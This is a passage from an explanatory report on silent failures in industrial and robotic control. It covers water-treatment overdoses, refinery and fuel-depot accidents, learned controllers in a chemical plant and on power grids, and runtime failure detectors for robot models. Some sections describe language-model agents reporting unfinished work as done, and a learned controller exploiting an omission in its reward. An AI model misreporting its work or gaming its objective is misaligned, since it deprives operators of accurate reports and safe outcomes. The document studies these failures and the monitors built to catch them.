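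The state regulator, MassDEP, later published a sample accident report about an invented water system, *Emergency Report Form 1* (2008). It closely resembles the Spencer case and shows how lye can build up. An operator leaves the lye pump in manual mode. At night the main water pumps stop because the storage tank is full, but the lye pump keeps adding its normal dose to water that is no longer being replaced. The first customers to turn on their taps in the morning receive water with a pH above 12. The high-level alarm works, but nobody has connected the device that should telephone an operator.

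In this scenario, manual mode had cut the link between the dose and the flow of water, so no controller was compensating for a false reading. The invented plant's remedies in the sample report include testing alarms every three months and installing controls that prevent the pumps from being left in manual mode. MWRA pointed out that its own plant had duplicate pH analysers connected to a control room staffed at all times. A small town may not be able to afford that, but it could use a cheaper alarm that telephones someone, as long as someone tests the telephone link too.

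A similar overdose occurred in Oxford, Massachusetts, in 2021. WaterWorld's *Mass. penalizes Aquarion Water Company for drinking water violation* reports that a valve malfunction let too much potassium hydroxide into the supply. The water company investigated after a customer complained of "slippery" shower water and a rash. It found a pH of 10 at the customer's home and 11 at another point, compared with a normal 7 to 7.5.

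### How the accidents compare

| | Texas City | Buncefield | Spencer |
|---|---|---|---|
| False or missing signal | Level reading fell as the tower filled, and the backup alarm was silent | Level reading froze, and the backup switch was disabled | Alarm did not reach anyone off site |
| Correct signal available | Feed rate into the tower | Pipeline flow, monitored elsewhere | The alarm inside the plant |
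| Duration | About 10 hours from the night filling to the explosion | About 3 hours | Overnight |
| What revealed the problem | The release and explosion | People who saw the vapour cloud | Discovery at the plant early next morning, as residents reported burns |

In each case, someone could have worked out what was happening from equipment that was already installed, but it was difficult to get that information to a person who could act on it. At Texas City and Buncefield, a better-designed screen or a shared flow reading might have helped more than another level alarm, especially an untested one.

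These accidents cannot show how often such failures happen, because investigators mostly study the ones that end badly. The CSB found excess liquid levels in 13 of the 16 startups of the Texas City tower between 2000 and the accident. None of those 13 startups caused an explosion, and BP did not investigate them.

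## What changes when the controller has learned its behaviour from data?

At Texas City, a false reading misled operators who were controlling the level in the tower by hand. In 2022, a controller that had learned by trial and error did a similar job at a Japanese chemical plant, holding the liquid level in a distillation column. A false reading could make that controller act wrongly, because it too depends on sensors.

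A controller that has learned its behaviour from data can also fail in new ways without setting off an alarm. It can encounter conditions that its training data did not include, or be trained on a goal that leaves out something operators took for granted. Its behaviour can change when someone updates it or alters its inputs, and agents built on language models can report a task as finished when it isn't. Most of the evidence for these failures comes from simulations, general arguments and other uses of AI, because learned models still seem to have little direct control over grids and plants.

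### A distillation column in Yokkaichi

The column belongs to ENEOS Materials and purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. Operators used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the level steady while using as much waste heat and as little steam as possible to heat the column. The plant's conventional controllers could not do this well, partly because the weather kept disturbing the process.

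Yokogawa, an automation company, supplied a controller trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for good results, and gradually finds a rule that earns more reward. The program practised on a simulator of the plant, and engineers then checked its choices against past and live operating data. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, produced with Yokogawa's support, describes a further six months in which the controller only recommended valve settings. Operators reviewed them and entered the ones they accepted.

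The controller then ran the column by itself for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. At their old pace, operators would have made about 3,400 rounds of adjustments in that time. Yokogawa (2022) reports that the product met its specifications throughout. ENEOS formally adopted the controller in March 2023, after a trial of almost a year. An ENEOS manager quoted by Control Global said that by 2026 the controller had been in use for more than four years without problems caused by the model.

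The companies' most striking claim is a 40% cut in steam use. According to a footnote in Yokogawa (2023), the cut is relative to the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level under manual control. The figure therefore does not describe the whole plant's energy use or show how much a better conventional controller might have saved. All the performance figures come from the two companies, one of which sells the controller.

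ENEOS kept its existing safety layers, and the ENEOS manager said that "the AI model was never the only safety barrier". Fixed rules limit what the controller can do. The plant's alarms remain active, as do its interlocks, which block an action unless certain conditions hold. The plant also has separate safety instrumentation, and operators can switch off the learned controller and return to conventional control.

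In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a staff member recalls that operators phoned several times during the 35 days to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of. They have since become comfortable with it, which is reasonable after years of good results. But an odd valve movement, which used to suggest that something was wrong, may now just be how the controller normally works.

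### Mostly an adviser in grid control rooms

AI has more authority at the edges of an electricity grid than in its control room. RAND, a US research organisation, describes systems that automatically adjust heating and cooling in commercial buildings, and others that delay appliances such as washing machines until demand is lower. These systems act in closed loop, but each controls only a small part of the load. RAND also writes that grid operators have begun using AI to monitor transmission lines and isolate faults, but does not say whether a person approves each action.

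US national laboratories mostly describe control-room AI as an assistant. *Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025), from the National Laboratory of the Rockies, presents eGridGPT, a chatbot meant to process power-system information quickly and be trustworthy enough to help operators. Argonne National Laboratory's *GridMind* uses AI agents for grid analysis, including reliability checks, scheduling and contingency planning. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory is testing tools with Amazon Web Services in its own operations centre. One of its researchers told AZoM that the aim is to "augment human oversight" (*PNNL Utilizes Neuro-Symbolic AI to Manage Rapid Data Center Loads*).

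Much of the work on learned controllers is still research. In July 2026 the US Department of Energy announced 278 AI projects, several of them for grid operations. POWER's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* reports that one team's models could complete studies for connecting data centres in minutes instead of months or years. An error in such a study could cause harm later, but it wouldn't immediately open a breaker.

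An AI tool that only advises operators, with no control over equipment, can still contribute to a silent failure. Choi's *Control Room of the Future* shows a dashboard from the Rockies laboratory that uses AI to interpret alarms. Operators have good reason to want such help, as the flood of alarms at Three Mile Island showed. But if the tool left out an important alarm, operators might assume that nothing was wrong, as FirstEnergy's operators did in 2003 when they received no alarms.

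### Conditions missing from the training data

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in a model's training data and the conditions in which it operates. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) warns that a learned model cannot be trusted on inputs outside the coverage of its training data, and that existing methods have difficulty determining whether a new input is well covered. This difficulty makes the failure silent, because the model produces an output for almost any set of numbers, and an output with no relevant training data behind it looks like any other.

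The model's confidence can even rise as it moves away from its data. Suppose a grid company trains a simple model to judge from total demand whether the grid is secure. In the company's records, demand ranged from 20 to 40 gigawatts (GW), and trouble came when it was high. The fitted model is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-0.5\,(36 - x)}}$$

where $x$ is demand in GW and $p$ is the model's confidence that the grid is secure. At 30 GW the confidence is 95%, and at 20 GW it is 99.97%. On a sunny holiday, demand falls to 15 GW, lower than on any day in the records, and the confidence rises to 99.997%. But very low demand brings its own danger of high voltage, as in Spain in 2025. The model is most confident on the day it has no data for, because its formula includes only the danger of high demand.

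A serious model would use many more inputs, including voltages, which would help in this case but make it harder to define which conditions the training data covers. The National Academies point out that any two camera images differ so much in raw pixels that every new image is far from all the training images. A distillation column is easier because it has far fewer sensors, and engineers can list the range of each one. But every reading can be within its usual range while the combination is new, for example on a cold night with an unusual feedstock.

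Feedback can then hide the model's error, as it hid the faulty chlorine analyser earlier. Suppose a plant can't measure the purity of its product continuously, so a model estimates the impurity from temperatures and pressures. A controller holds the estimate at 0.5%, and the model's stated margin of error is 0.1 percentage points. The plant then switches to a feedstock that wasn't in the model's training data, and the true impurity rises to 1.1%. The display still shows 0.5%, and the stated margin doesn't change, because engineers calculated it from tests on the old feedstock. Operators would need a laboratory sample to discover the problem.

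The ENEOS controller handled seasonal temperature changes of about 40°C and daily changes in feedstock, so a learned controller can work across a wide range of ordinary conditions. Emergencies are harder to prepare for because they are rare. RAND warns that an AI system could make erratic decisions during a natural disaster that is poorly represented in its training data, when the grid also has the least room for mistakes.

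The National Academies also compare typical error rates. A 5% error rate counts as excellent on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, while engineers can build conventional safety-critical subsystems with failure rates below one in a billion. The comparison is rough, because mislabelling one photograph is not a system failure. But the gap is so large that the National Academies consider it essentially impossible to close with statistical learning alone, so the rest of the system has to tolerate the model's mistakes.

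### What the reward leaves out

A controller trained by reinforcement learning can also do what its designers rewarded and still cause harm. Takamitsu Matsubara, a professor at the institute that helped develop the ENEOS algorithm, says in Yokogawa's announcement that the design of the reward function is the key to the method. At Yokkaichi the goals included a steady level, good product and low steam use. Neither company reports that the reward left out anything important, so we need an invented example to show how this could happen.

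Suppose a water company rewards a controller for keeping chlorine at 1.0 mg/L where water leaves the treatment plant, keeping the storage tank above a minimum level, and using little electricity. Lifting water into the tank takes extra energy, so the controller learns to keep the tank nearly full and supply most customers directly from the plant. Water that used to spend two days in the tank now spends six. If the chlorine decays by 30% a day, in continuous terms, the concentration in the water leaving the tank falls:

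$$e^{-0.3 \times 2} \approx 0.55 \text{ mg/L}, \qquad e^{-0.3 \times 6} \approx 0.17 \text{ mg/L}$$

Customers who depend on the tank now get water with much less disinfectant, even though the analyser at the plant reads 1.0, the tank is full, and the electricity bill is lower. The operators had always refreshed the tank every couple of days, but nobody wrote this into the reward because nobody thought of it as a separate goal.

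The reward does not include the age of the water, so even a small saving in electricity raises it, however old the water gets. A person who forgot to mention the tank in the reward would probably still not leave it untouched for a week. A program that searches thousands of strategies for a higher reward is much more likely to exploit the omission.

Conventional optimisation software also ignores consequences that its designers leave out. However, an engineer can read a written rule and ask why it never refreshes the tank. A learned rule may consist of thousands of fitted numbers, so the engineer has to infer the omission from the controller's behaviour. The risk may also be greater when a learned controller replaces experienced people, as it did at ENEOS, because some of what they do is habit that nobody has written down. Operators reviewed every recommendation for six months, so they could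 have noticed a missing habit if the situation that called for it came up in that time.

RAND gives an example that raises an ethical problem. An AI system that maximises grid performance might divert electricity away from older, less efficient homes because its objective doesn't penalise this. The residents would notice immediately, but the performance figures might show an improvement.

### New versions and changed inputs

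Approval of a learned controller applies to a particular model connected to particular inputs, and both can change. Suppose a plant's temperature transmitters send their readings as a percentage of their range, and technicians replace one that covered 0 to 150°C with one that covers 0 to 200°C. They update the control-room display but forget the separate conversion that feeds the learned controller. At 100°C the new transmitter sends 50%. The display correctly shows 100°C, but the controller receives half of 150, or 75°C.

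A check for unfamiliar inputs would not catch this mistake, because 75°C is an ordinary temperature. Operators would not catch it on their screens either, because the temperature displayed there is correct. A conventional controller with the same mistake would hold the displayed temperature visibly away from its setpoint. But a learned controller that combines twenty inputs might perform only slightly worse, and staff could attribute the difference to the weather.

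A new model version can make fewer bad decisions overall but more of them when they matter most. Suppose the old version makes a bad decision in 1% of ordinary hours and 5% of storm hours, and the new version does so in 0.5% and 30%. If storms make up 1% of all hours, the overall rate falls from 1.04% to about 0.8%. Anyone who compares only the overall rates will install the new version, even though it makes bad decisions six times as often in storms.

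It's not entirely clear which version of the Yokkaichi controller has the long record. In 2023 Yokogawa announced that the same control model could stay in use after the plant was modified during a routine shutdown. In its later account of the project, Yokogawa writes that a new and more stable version began operating in April 2022, after scheduled maintenance. The two statements may concern different shutdowns. Either way, the 35-day test and the later years of operation didn't all use one unchanged model. When Yokogawa interviewed staff, they were building another version and said they could go straight back to the current one if the new one didn't work, which is a sensible plan if the new version fails visibly.

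Language models add another difficulty, because the supplier may control the updates. Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, warn in *How Frontier AI Reshapes System-Level Security Risk Dynamics in Critical Infrastructure* that a compromise in the AI supply chain could affect otherwise independent organisations at the same time. They are mainly concerned with attacks, but a faulty update could spread in the same way. Two neighbouring grid companies would gain little from checking each other's work if both relied on the same model and it made the same mistake for both.

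### Agents that report unfinished work as done

A language-model agent is a language model connected to software tools that let it carry out a task in several steps. Suppose an operator asks an agent to reduce the flow into a tank. The agent sends a lower setpoint, the control system accepts it, and the agent reports that it has reduced the flow. But a technician has left the valve in manual mode, so the new setpoint has no effect. A similar error occurred at Three Mile Island, where a lamp showed the command sent to a valve instead of the valve's position. An agent can also report a change without having sent any command, because its report is generated text, not a measurement.

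*Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (Liu, 2026) reports rates of failure without error messages, from more than 40,000 controlled trials and a large commercial deployment. The agents handled general tasks, not grids or plants. In one experiment, Liu passed data through chains of different lengths and measured how much of the result was still consistent. The last column shows how much would be consistent if every extra step lost the same share as the first.

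| Steps in the chain | Consistency measured by Liu | Consistency with a constant loss per step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 87.4% | 87.4% |
| 3 | 74.1% | 76.4% |
| 5 | 51.8% | 58.4% |
| 10 | 23.5% | 29.8% |

The measured results are slightly worse than a constant loss at each step would produce, so errors may make later errors more likely. Even with a constant loss, ten steps that each look fairly reliable would leave less than a third of the result intact. Liu also found that agents followed established rules 94% of the time in their first ten sessions and 61% of the time around the two-hundredth. In every failure Liu observed, the failing component still reported that it was working, and other components or outside audits found the problem.

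These figures need independent confirmation, because Liu works for a company and proposes that company's engineering method as the remedy. The paper's evidence also does not establish its claim that silent failures are inevitable in such systems. Liu argues that the failures can't be bugs because they recur under identical conditions, but many ordinary bugs also recur under identical conditions. In another of Liu's tests, ten agents writing to the same record at once corrupted it in 98% of cases, but a protective protocol reduced this to zero, so that problem was not inevitable.

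The rates could be higher or lower in a control room. An agent there might have fewer steps to complete and better instruments for checking its work, but it might also have to work with old manuals and incomplete data. Thapa and colleagues describe a hypothetical assistant that recommends an unsafe switching action because an attacker has altered one of its sources. A hurried operator accepts the recommendation because it looks consistent with procedure, and other tools then reuse the same wrong information. An out-of-date wiring diagram could have the same effect without any attacker.

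### Many AI operators on one simulated grid

The failures so far each involve a single model. *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game*, a RAND working paper by Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues (2025), simulates what might happen when many companies on the same grid use AI.

Their simulation is a game with two kinds of players. Generators try to produce power cheaply, and load aggregators, which manage demand for groups of customers, gain by supplying more of it. Everyone pays a penalty if generation and demand don't match. At each step one player may change its output or load, and it picks an action $a$ with probability

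$$\Pr(a) = \frac{e^{T u(a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{T u(a')}}$$

where $u(a)$ is the player's payoff from the action and $T$ sets how strongly it prefers better payoffs. Players usually choose well but occasionally make a poor choice. In the main experiment, players with AI could choose from every possible action, while players without it could choose only actions close to their current one. The researchers ran 50 simulations of 1,000 steps for each setting, with between one and twelve AI users of each kind.

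With a few AI users, the grid's overall score rose steadily towards the best level. As the number of AI users increased, the score rose faster, but more runs then dropped to a much worse level. In the researchers' version of the game without AI, no run that settled at that level recovered.

The way the game models AI largely explains this. If one action is best and each of the others is a thousandth as likely to be chosen, a player with 10 other actions makes a poor choice about 1% of the time, while a player with 200 does so about 17% of the time. The mistakes can also be larger, because the longer list includes drastic changes. The next player may be unable to compensate, especially if it can make only small adjustments or is the wrong kind of player.

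Tapia and colleagues also tested AI that acts more often, loses its network connection less often, or picks the best action more reliably. None of these changes caused a similar decline. They changed one ability at a time, so the main experiment doesn't show what happens when AI users have more options and are also better at choosing among them, which is presumably what a company would pay for. They couldn't fully reproduce the results of the game they adapted, and they describe their findings as suggestive.

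RAND's popular summary goes further than the working paper by describing operators without AI as struggling to make sense of the AI users' unexpected moves. The game doesn't model confusion, and according to the working paper, the operators without AI stabilised the grid because their mistakes were small. The decline might not be silent on a real grid, since a mismatch between generation and demand shifts the frequency, which control rooms watch closely.

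The most useful result may be that tightly limiting the AI's choices prevented the worst outcome but reduced the benefit, at least in this game. When the researchers restricted AI users to small changes but left their other advantages in place, the grid settled at a stable score of about −970,000. That was far better than the bad level of about −4.5 million, but worse than the average of about −15,000 with very few AI users.

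### The case for learned control

Learned control should be compared with the control it replaces, which may be a tired crew working by hand, as at Texas City. At Yokkaichi, the learned controller holds the level within 5% of its target at any hour, and staff hope to reach 2%. One operator told Yokogawa that the controller can operate both valves at once, which a person can't do. A steadier process also gives operators more time for other problems and may make a real fault easier to see.

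ENEOS also chose the task well. It looked for a job that conventional controllers did badly and that had useful data and a clear goal, and it left the rest of the plant alone. Thapa and colleagues use the term "bounded deployment" for a system with deliberately limited authority, connections and potential for harm. The Yokkaichi controller fits that description fairly well, since it moves two valves within fixed limits and staff can switch it off.

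AI could also benefit grids. RAND researchers modelled a very cold week in Europe and found that automatic control of heating and cooling in buildings more than doubled energy reserves and cut average costs by about 10%. Shifting demand to other hours improved reserves but hardly changed prices, and AI control of wind turbines saved almost nothing.

The consultancy Gartner predicts that a misconfigured AI system will shut down critical infrastructure in a G20 country by 2028, but IT Brief Australia's *Gartner warns misconfigured AI could halt G20 power* (2026) gives no evidence for the date. None of the companies, laboratories or researchers cited here reports that a learned controller caused an accident in a grid or process plant.

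That is only mildly reassuring, because there has been so little experience. If a controller runs for four years without a failure, the upper limit on its failure rate, by a standard statistical rule with 95% confidence, is about three failures in four years. The record at Yokkaichi is therefore compatible with an average of one failure every 16 months, even if the model and the plant did not change and staff would have noticed every failure.

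## How does a robot do the wrong thing without reporting an error?

The learned controller at Yokkaichi moves two valves, and its plant has separate safety equipment. A robot arm with a learned controller can move in far more ways, and often only its cameras can show whether a movement worked. The arm can miss a cup, move its empty gripper across the table and open it above the shelf without reporting an error, because every motor did what the software commanded.

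### From the camera to the motors

In a conventional robot, one program finds objects in the camera images, another estimates the robot's own position, a third plans a path, and a fourth converts the path into motor commands. Each program usually assumes the previous one's output is correct. The robot stops with an error if its motor controllers detect that a joint is lagging behind its command or drawing too much current. But these checks don't test whether the command itself is correct, so the robot reports no error when it moves accurately to the wrong place.

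The planner may be using an out-of-date map, as in the warehouse example earlier, or data from a sensor that has drifted. If a mobile robot's heading estimate is off by 1 degree, then after 20 metres the robot is 35 centimetres to one side of its estimated position. A robot 70 centimetres wide has 15 centimetres to spare on each side of a one-metre doorway, so it would hit the frame while its display showed it passing through the middle.

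Occlusion causes a different mistake. A camera can't see behind a stack of boxes, and software that finds no object there may mark the space as free when it should be marked unknown. The planner then treats the unchecked space as empty.

Robots can also continue a task after a step has failed. A simple program moves on to the next step once the gripper has finished closing, whether or not it is holding anything. The lamp at Three Mile Island had the same weakness, because it showed that a valve had been commanded to close, not whether it had closed. With a rigid cup, the program can easily detect a missed grip by checking how far the gripper closed. The gripper stops at 7 centimetres on a cup 7 centimetres wide, but closes completely when empty. This check is much less reliable for a thin cloth or a soft bag.

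Finally, an action can suit the instruction but not the scene. Or's list of causes of silent failure includes "hallucinated affordances", where a model treats an object, surface or path as usable when it isn't. An action can also be possible but have side effects that the instruction didn't mention. In tests in *Progress Probes $P^2$* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026), a robot arm had to put an open bag of candy into a bin without spilling any, and pick up a blue spoon without pushing a brown one off the plate. A check only for whether the bag was in the bin would count the first task as a success even if there was candy all over the table.

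### Models that go straight from images to movements

Many newer robots replace most of this chain with a single vision-language-action model (VLA). Developers take a model trained on images and text and train it further on recordings of robots carrying out tasks. The VLA takes camera images, the robot's current position and a written instruction such as "pick up the marker and place it in the cup", and produces a short sequence of movements. The robot carries out the first part of the sequence, then the model plans again from new images.

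*SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) cites success rates of 80–90% for VLAs on tasks they were trained on, and 30–60% on unfamiliar tasks without further training. The drop is an example of distribution shift, but a VLA can also fail in familiar conditions. Many of these models choose their movements partly at random, and *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) notes that an unlucky random choice can be enough to make a task fail.

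In a conventional robot, an engineer can check whether the software has recorded a cup as held. A vision-language-action model (VLA) normally has no such record, because any information about the grasp is spread across thousands of internal numbers. The model also doesn't have to determine whether the grasp worked before it produces the next movement. In simulated tests by Gu and colleagues, two VLAs missed an object but still went on to make the placing movement. Other failures were easier to see, such as an arm that froze, shook on the spot or moved out of the camera's view.

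### A definition of silent failure for robots

The formal definition in Or's preprint is a company founder's proposal, not an established standard. It assumes that some checking step stands between the model and the motors and decides whether to authorise each action:

$$F_t = \mathbb{1}[\rho_t = \text{authorize}]\;\mathbb{1}[(M_t = 0) \lor (V_t = 0)]$$

Here $\rho_t$ is the decision at time $t$. $M_t$ is 1 if the true physical state permits the action and 0 otherwise, and $V_t$ is 1 if the available evidence is good enough to act on and 0 otherwise. Each $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the condition in its brackets holds. A silent failure ($F_t = 1$) therefore occurs when the system authorises an action even though the true state does not permit it or the evidence is not good enough.

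The second condition makes this definition broader than the usual idea of a failure. A robot that speeds round a blind corner counts as having failed silently even if the corridor is empty. This is sensible for safety, since a robot that keeps doing this will eventually meet someone coming the other way. But the number of silent failures counted then depends on how much evidence somebody decided to require.

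The definition also misses some failures. $M_t$ depends on the true state but uses the same list of constraints as the robot's own check. If nobody included "don't spill the candy" in that list, the definition doesn't count a spill as a failure. This is again the problem of a wrong specification, which better sensors wouldn't solve.

Or illustrates the definition with a mobile robot that has to stop before it reaches an obstacle. The distance it needs is

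$$d_{\text{stop}} = v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2a} + d_{\text{margin}}$$

where $v$ is the speed, $\tau$ the delay before braking starts, $a$ the deceleration and $d_{\text{margin}}$ a safety margin. At 1.2 metres per second, the robot travels 0.30 metres during a delay of 0.25 seconds. Braking at 1.6 m/s² takes another 0.45 metres, and a margin of 0.2 metres brings the total to 0.95. If an occlusion leaves only 0.8 metres that the robot's sensors can vouch for, the checking step should refuse the movement or change it. Slowing to 1.0 metre per second would be enough, because the robot would then need only 0.76 metres.

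Suppose the robot goes ahead at full speed and an obstacle is 0.8 metres away. It stops with 5 centimetres to spare, and probably nobody learns that it should have slowed down. If the obstacle is 0.6 metres away, the robot hits it at about 0.7 metres per second.

The calculation is simple enough for many robots to run continuously, but it depends on an accurate clearance. If an old map showed three metres of open floor, the movement would pass the same check with no error in the arithmetic. The model's confidence doesn't help, because an action can be very typical of the training data and still drive the robot into a newly delivered box.

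### What speed limits and protective stops cover

Conventional robot safety focuses on preventing robots from injuring people. The main international standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, whose 2025 edition covers both the robots and the workplaces built around them. A protective stop halts the robot automatically, for example when somebody opens a gate or steps through a light beam. Where people and robots share a space, the robot can slow down and stop as a person approaches, or limit the force and pressure of any contact. The 2025 edition includes guidance on shared spaces that ISO previously published separately.

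A robot can harm people even when it works correctly. In 1984 the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health investigated a death at a die-casting plant in Michigan. A worker had entered the working area of a running robot, presumably to clear scrap metal from the floor. The back end of the robot pinned him against a steel pole that was there to restrict the movement of its arm. The robot was carrying out its programmed cycle, which took no account of where people were. A sensor that stopped the robot whenever somebody entered the area would probably have saved him.

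These protections don't depend on the robot's software understanding its task, so they are especially useful when that software is a VLA. For the same reason, they can't detect whether a movement is right for the task. A robot arm can stay within every limit on speed and force while pouring from the wrong bottle in a laboratory, placing a part upside down, or leaving a knife where somebody will reach for a spoon. To catch such mistakes, engineers need to monitor the task as well as the motion.

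### Detecting a failing run

Several research groups have built detectors that monitor a learned robot controller while it works and warn when the task is likely to fail. Most compute a score several times a second and raise an alarm when it crosses a threshold. The detectors differ mainly in the signal they use to compute the score.

Xu and colleagues measure how unusual the camera images and the robot's position are compared with successful demonstrations. They tested this and several other signals on four simulated tasks and on a real two-armed robot that folded a towel and cleaned up a spill. They report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successes that triggered no alarm. Guessing would score 50%. The best signals averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robot, and the alarm usually came before a successful run would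 have finished. These averages use whichever signal did best in each case, so a single signal chosen in advance would probably do somewhat worse.

Raising an alarm whenever images are unusual causes many false alarms, because a robot can often cope with something new. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, therefore also have the controller generate many possible movements for the same moment and measure how widely these vary. Their system raises an alarm only if the images are unfamiliar and the movements vary widely. They tested it on three simulated tasks and two real ones, in which an arm folded a rope into a pretzel shape and a mobile robot pushed a chair.

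Bhardwaj and colleagues use the VLA's internal numbers to estimate how much of the task remains, then compare the estimate with the time elapsed. If successful runs take 20 seconds on average, half the task should remain after 10 seconds. An estimate of 80% remaining at that point gives a score of 0.3, and a higher score means the robot is further behind. Their main test used 600 simulated runs across six tasks, and half of the runs were failures. They also retested Gu and colleagues' detectors, which learn from both successful and failed runs to recognise failure in a VLA's internal numbers.

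| Detector | Failures detected | Successful runs wrongly flagged | Average time of alarm, as a share of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Römer and colleagues, sensitive threshold | 91% | 35% | 30% |
| Römer and colleagues, stricter threshold | 72% | 16% | 47% |
| Bhardwaj and colleagues | 64% | 5% | 60% |
| Gu and colleagues, version without memory of earlier steps | 77% | 5% | 75% |
| Gu and colleagues, version with memory | 72% | 5% | 53% |

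The first two rows come from different robots and tasks than the last three, so the table can't show which detector is best, but it does show how many missed failures and false alarms a user would have to accept. If a robot attempted a task 1,000 times and succeeded 900 times, a detector with the first row's rates would catch 91 of the 100 failures but also interrupt 315 successful runs, so more than three-quarters of its alarms would be false. A detector with the third row's rates would interrupt only 45 successful runs but miss 36 failures. A company couldn't leave the robot unattended with either detector if a single failure could hurt someone.

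The timing of an alarm matters as much as the detection rate. A warning 12 seconds into a 20-second task may leave enough time to stop a robot that is heading towards the wrong shelf, but it comes too late to save a cup that broke after five seconds. Bhardwaj and colleagues' detector had caught only 19% of the failures by the halfway point.

Some of the detectors' published success may also come from differences in how long runs last. Gu and colleagues note that one popular simulator ends a run as soon as the robot succeeds, while failed runs continue to the time limit, so a detector that only measured elapsed time would separate the two perfectly. They corrected for this by comparing runs of a task over the same length of time. Bhardwaj and colleagues describe no such correction, and elapsed time is part of their score, so their results could be somewhat inflated. Römer and colleagues likewise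 found that detectors which add up their scores over the whole run recognise failures mainly because failed runs last longer. In practice, a timer works well for detecting a stuck robot, but it responds late and can't detect a robot that finishes the wrong task on time.

### Erratic robots and smooth ones

A robot that keeps changing its plan is fairly easy to catch. A VLA typically makes a new plan before the robot has finished the old one, so consecutive plans overlap. If the old plan had the hand moving left during the next second and the new plan has it moving right, something may be wrong. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) reports that a check of this kind caught 99% of erratic failures in a box-closing task.

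But a robot can also carry out a consistent plan that doesn't accomplish the task, which is much closer to a silent failure. To catch this, the same work adds a vision-language model that uses video of the robot to judge whether the task is progressing. The two methods together caught every failure, with false alarms in 13% of successful runs.

Such large models are slow. In Bhardwaj and colleagues' tests, one took about 0.55 seconds per judgement, and a robot moving at Or's 1.2 metres per second would travel 66 centimetres in that time. Their own detector took less than a ten-thousandth of a second because it reuses numbers the VLA has already computed.

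Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026) present a faster method with the same goal in *VLA-FAIL*. It combines the comparison of overlapping plans with a measure of how far the VLA's internal numbers are from those it produced on its training data. This distance can rise even when the movements look smooth. They tested the method on six real tasks with two VLAs, in roughly 80 runs for each pairing, and scored it by the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 for a detector that catches every failure without a false alarm.

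The detector's results depended heavily on which VLA controlled the robot. On a task with cups, the score was 0.93 with one model and 0.63 with the other, and on a task with a drawer it was 0.91 and 0.68. Part of the gap may reflect how often each model failed, because this measure tends to be lower when failures are rare. Even so, a company that replaced its VLA would have to retest the detector.

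### When the task or the room is new

A general-purpose robot will regularly get tasks that its failure detector was not trained on. Gu and colleagues tested this on a real arm with 13 tasks, including closing a drawer, unfolding a cloth and putting a lid on a pot, with 30 successful and 30 failed runs of each. They trained the detector on ten tasks and tested it on the other three, repeating this with different splits. Their score is the chance that the detector rates a failed run as more suspicious than a successful one, so guessing gives 50%. The detector scored 87% on familiar tasks but only 64% on new ones, where every other method they tried did worse.

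In simulation the drop was much smaller, from 81% to 78% on average. Gu and colleagues suggest that the real tasks were more varied, so their failures had less in common. A detector can learn to recognise a frozen or flailing arm in one task and then spot it in another, but a badly folded cloth may not resemble failures in other tasks.

Bhardwaj and colleagues later compared several detectors on tasks the detectors had not been trained on. The scores work the same way, with 0.5 for guessing, but they measure how well a detector judges single moments instead of whole runs.

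| Detector | Simulation, familiar tasks | Simulation, new tasks | Real arm, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues, version without memory | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.60 |
| Xu and colleagues, main signal | 0.89 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Römer and colleagues, unfamiliar images only | 0.85 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Römer and colleagues, scattered movements only | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| Bhardwaj and colleagues | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.81 |

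The two detectors that look for unusual inputs do little better than guessing on new simulated tasks, because everything about a new task is unusual. This is a harsh test for them, since their designers built them for robots with a single task. The progress estimate holds up best, perhaps because falling behind schedule means much the same in every task. But the VLA had trained on all of these tasks, so the comparison doesn't show what happens when a task is new to both the robot and its detector. The real-arm results also come from only 20 runs of each task.

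Failure detectors can become unreliable when a robot's surroundings change, even if its task stays the same. Xu and colleagues started the folding task with a crumpled towel and a blue spatula beside it. For the spill task, they gave the robot a green towel, although it had trained only with white and grey ones. Some detectors with thresholds set on familiar runs then flagged most runs as failures, including successful ones. The researchers partly defend these alarms because the successful runs were often slow and jerky. Setting new thresholds from successful runs in the new conditions helped, but somebody must first notice that the conditions have changed.

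The mathematical guarantees that come with some detectors have the same limit. With their stricter threshold, Römer and colleagues can prove that false alarms stay below a chosen rate, which they set between 1% and 10%, but only in conditions like those used to set the threshold. In tests that also included blocks of other sizes and a rope twisted around its own axis, the detector wrongly flagged 16% of successful runs. No comparable guarantee covers missed failures, because proving one would require examples of those failures in advance.

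Detectors that use a VLA's internal numbers have another weakness. They depend on the same images as the controller, so a failure that barely changes those images may barely change the numbers. Bhardwaj and colleagues suspect this is why their detector did badly when the arm poured coffee beans into a bowl, since a few spilled beans take up very little of the picture. A scale under the bowl would detect the missing beans without the camera.

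## Why do human supervisors miss quiet failures?

Every robot failure detector described above missed some failures, and companies usually expect a person to catch what the software misses. Grids and chemical plants rely on people in the same way. Staff were on duty in the control rooms in Ohio, at Texas City and at Buncefield, but they all learned of the problem too late.

Psychologists have found that people can't keep their attention on an uneventful screen for long, check equipment less often when it seems dependable, and lose track of a process they no longer control. Alarms can compensate for these weaknesses, but operators stop believing them when too many go off.

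### The ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why automation can make the operator's job harder. Lisanne Bainbridge was a psychologist at University College London who wrote mainly about process plants. Her paper argues from other researchers' studies and reports no new experiment.

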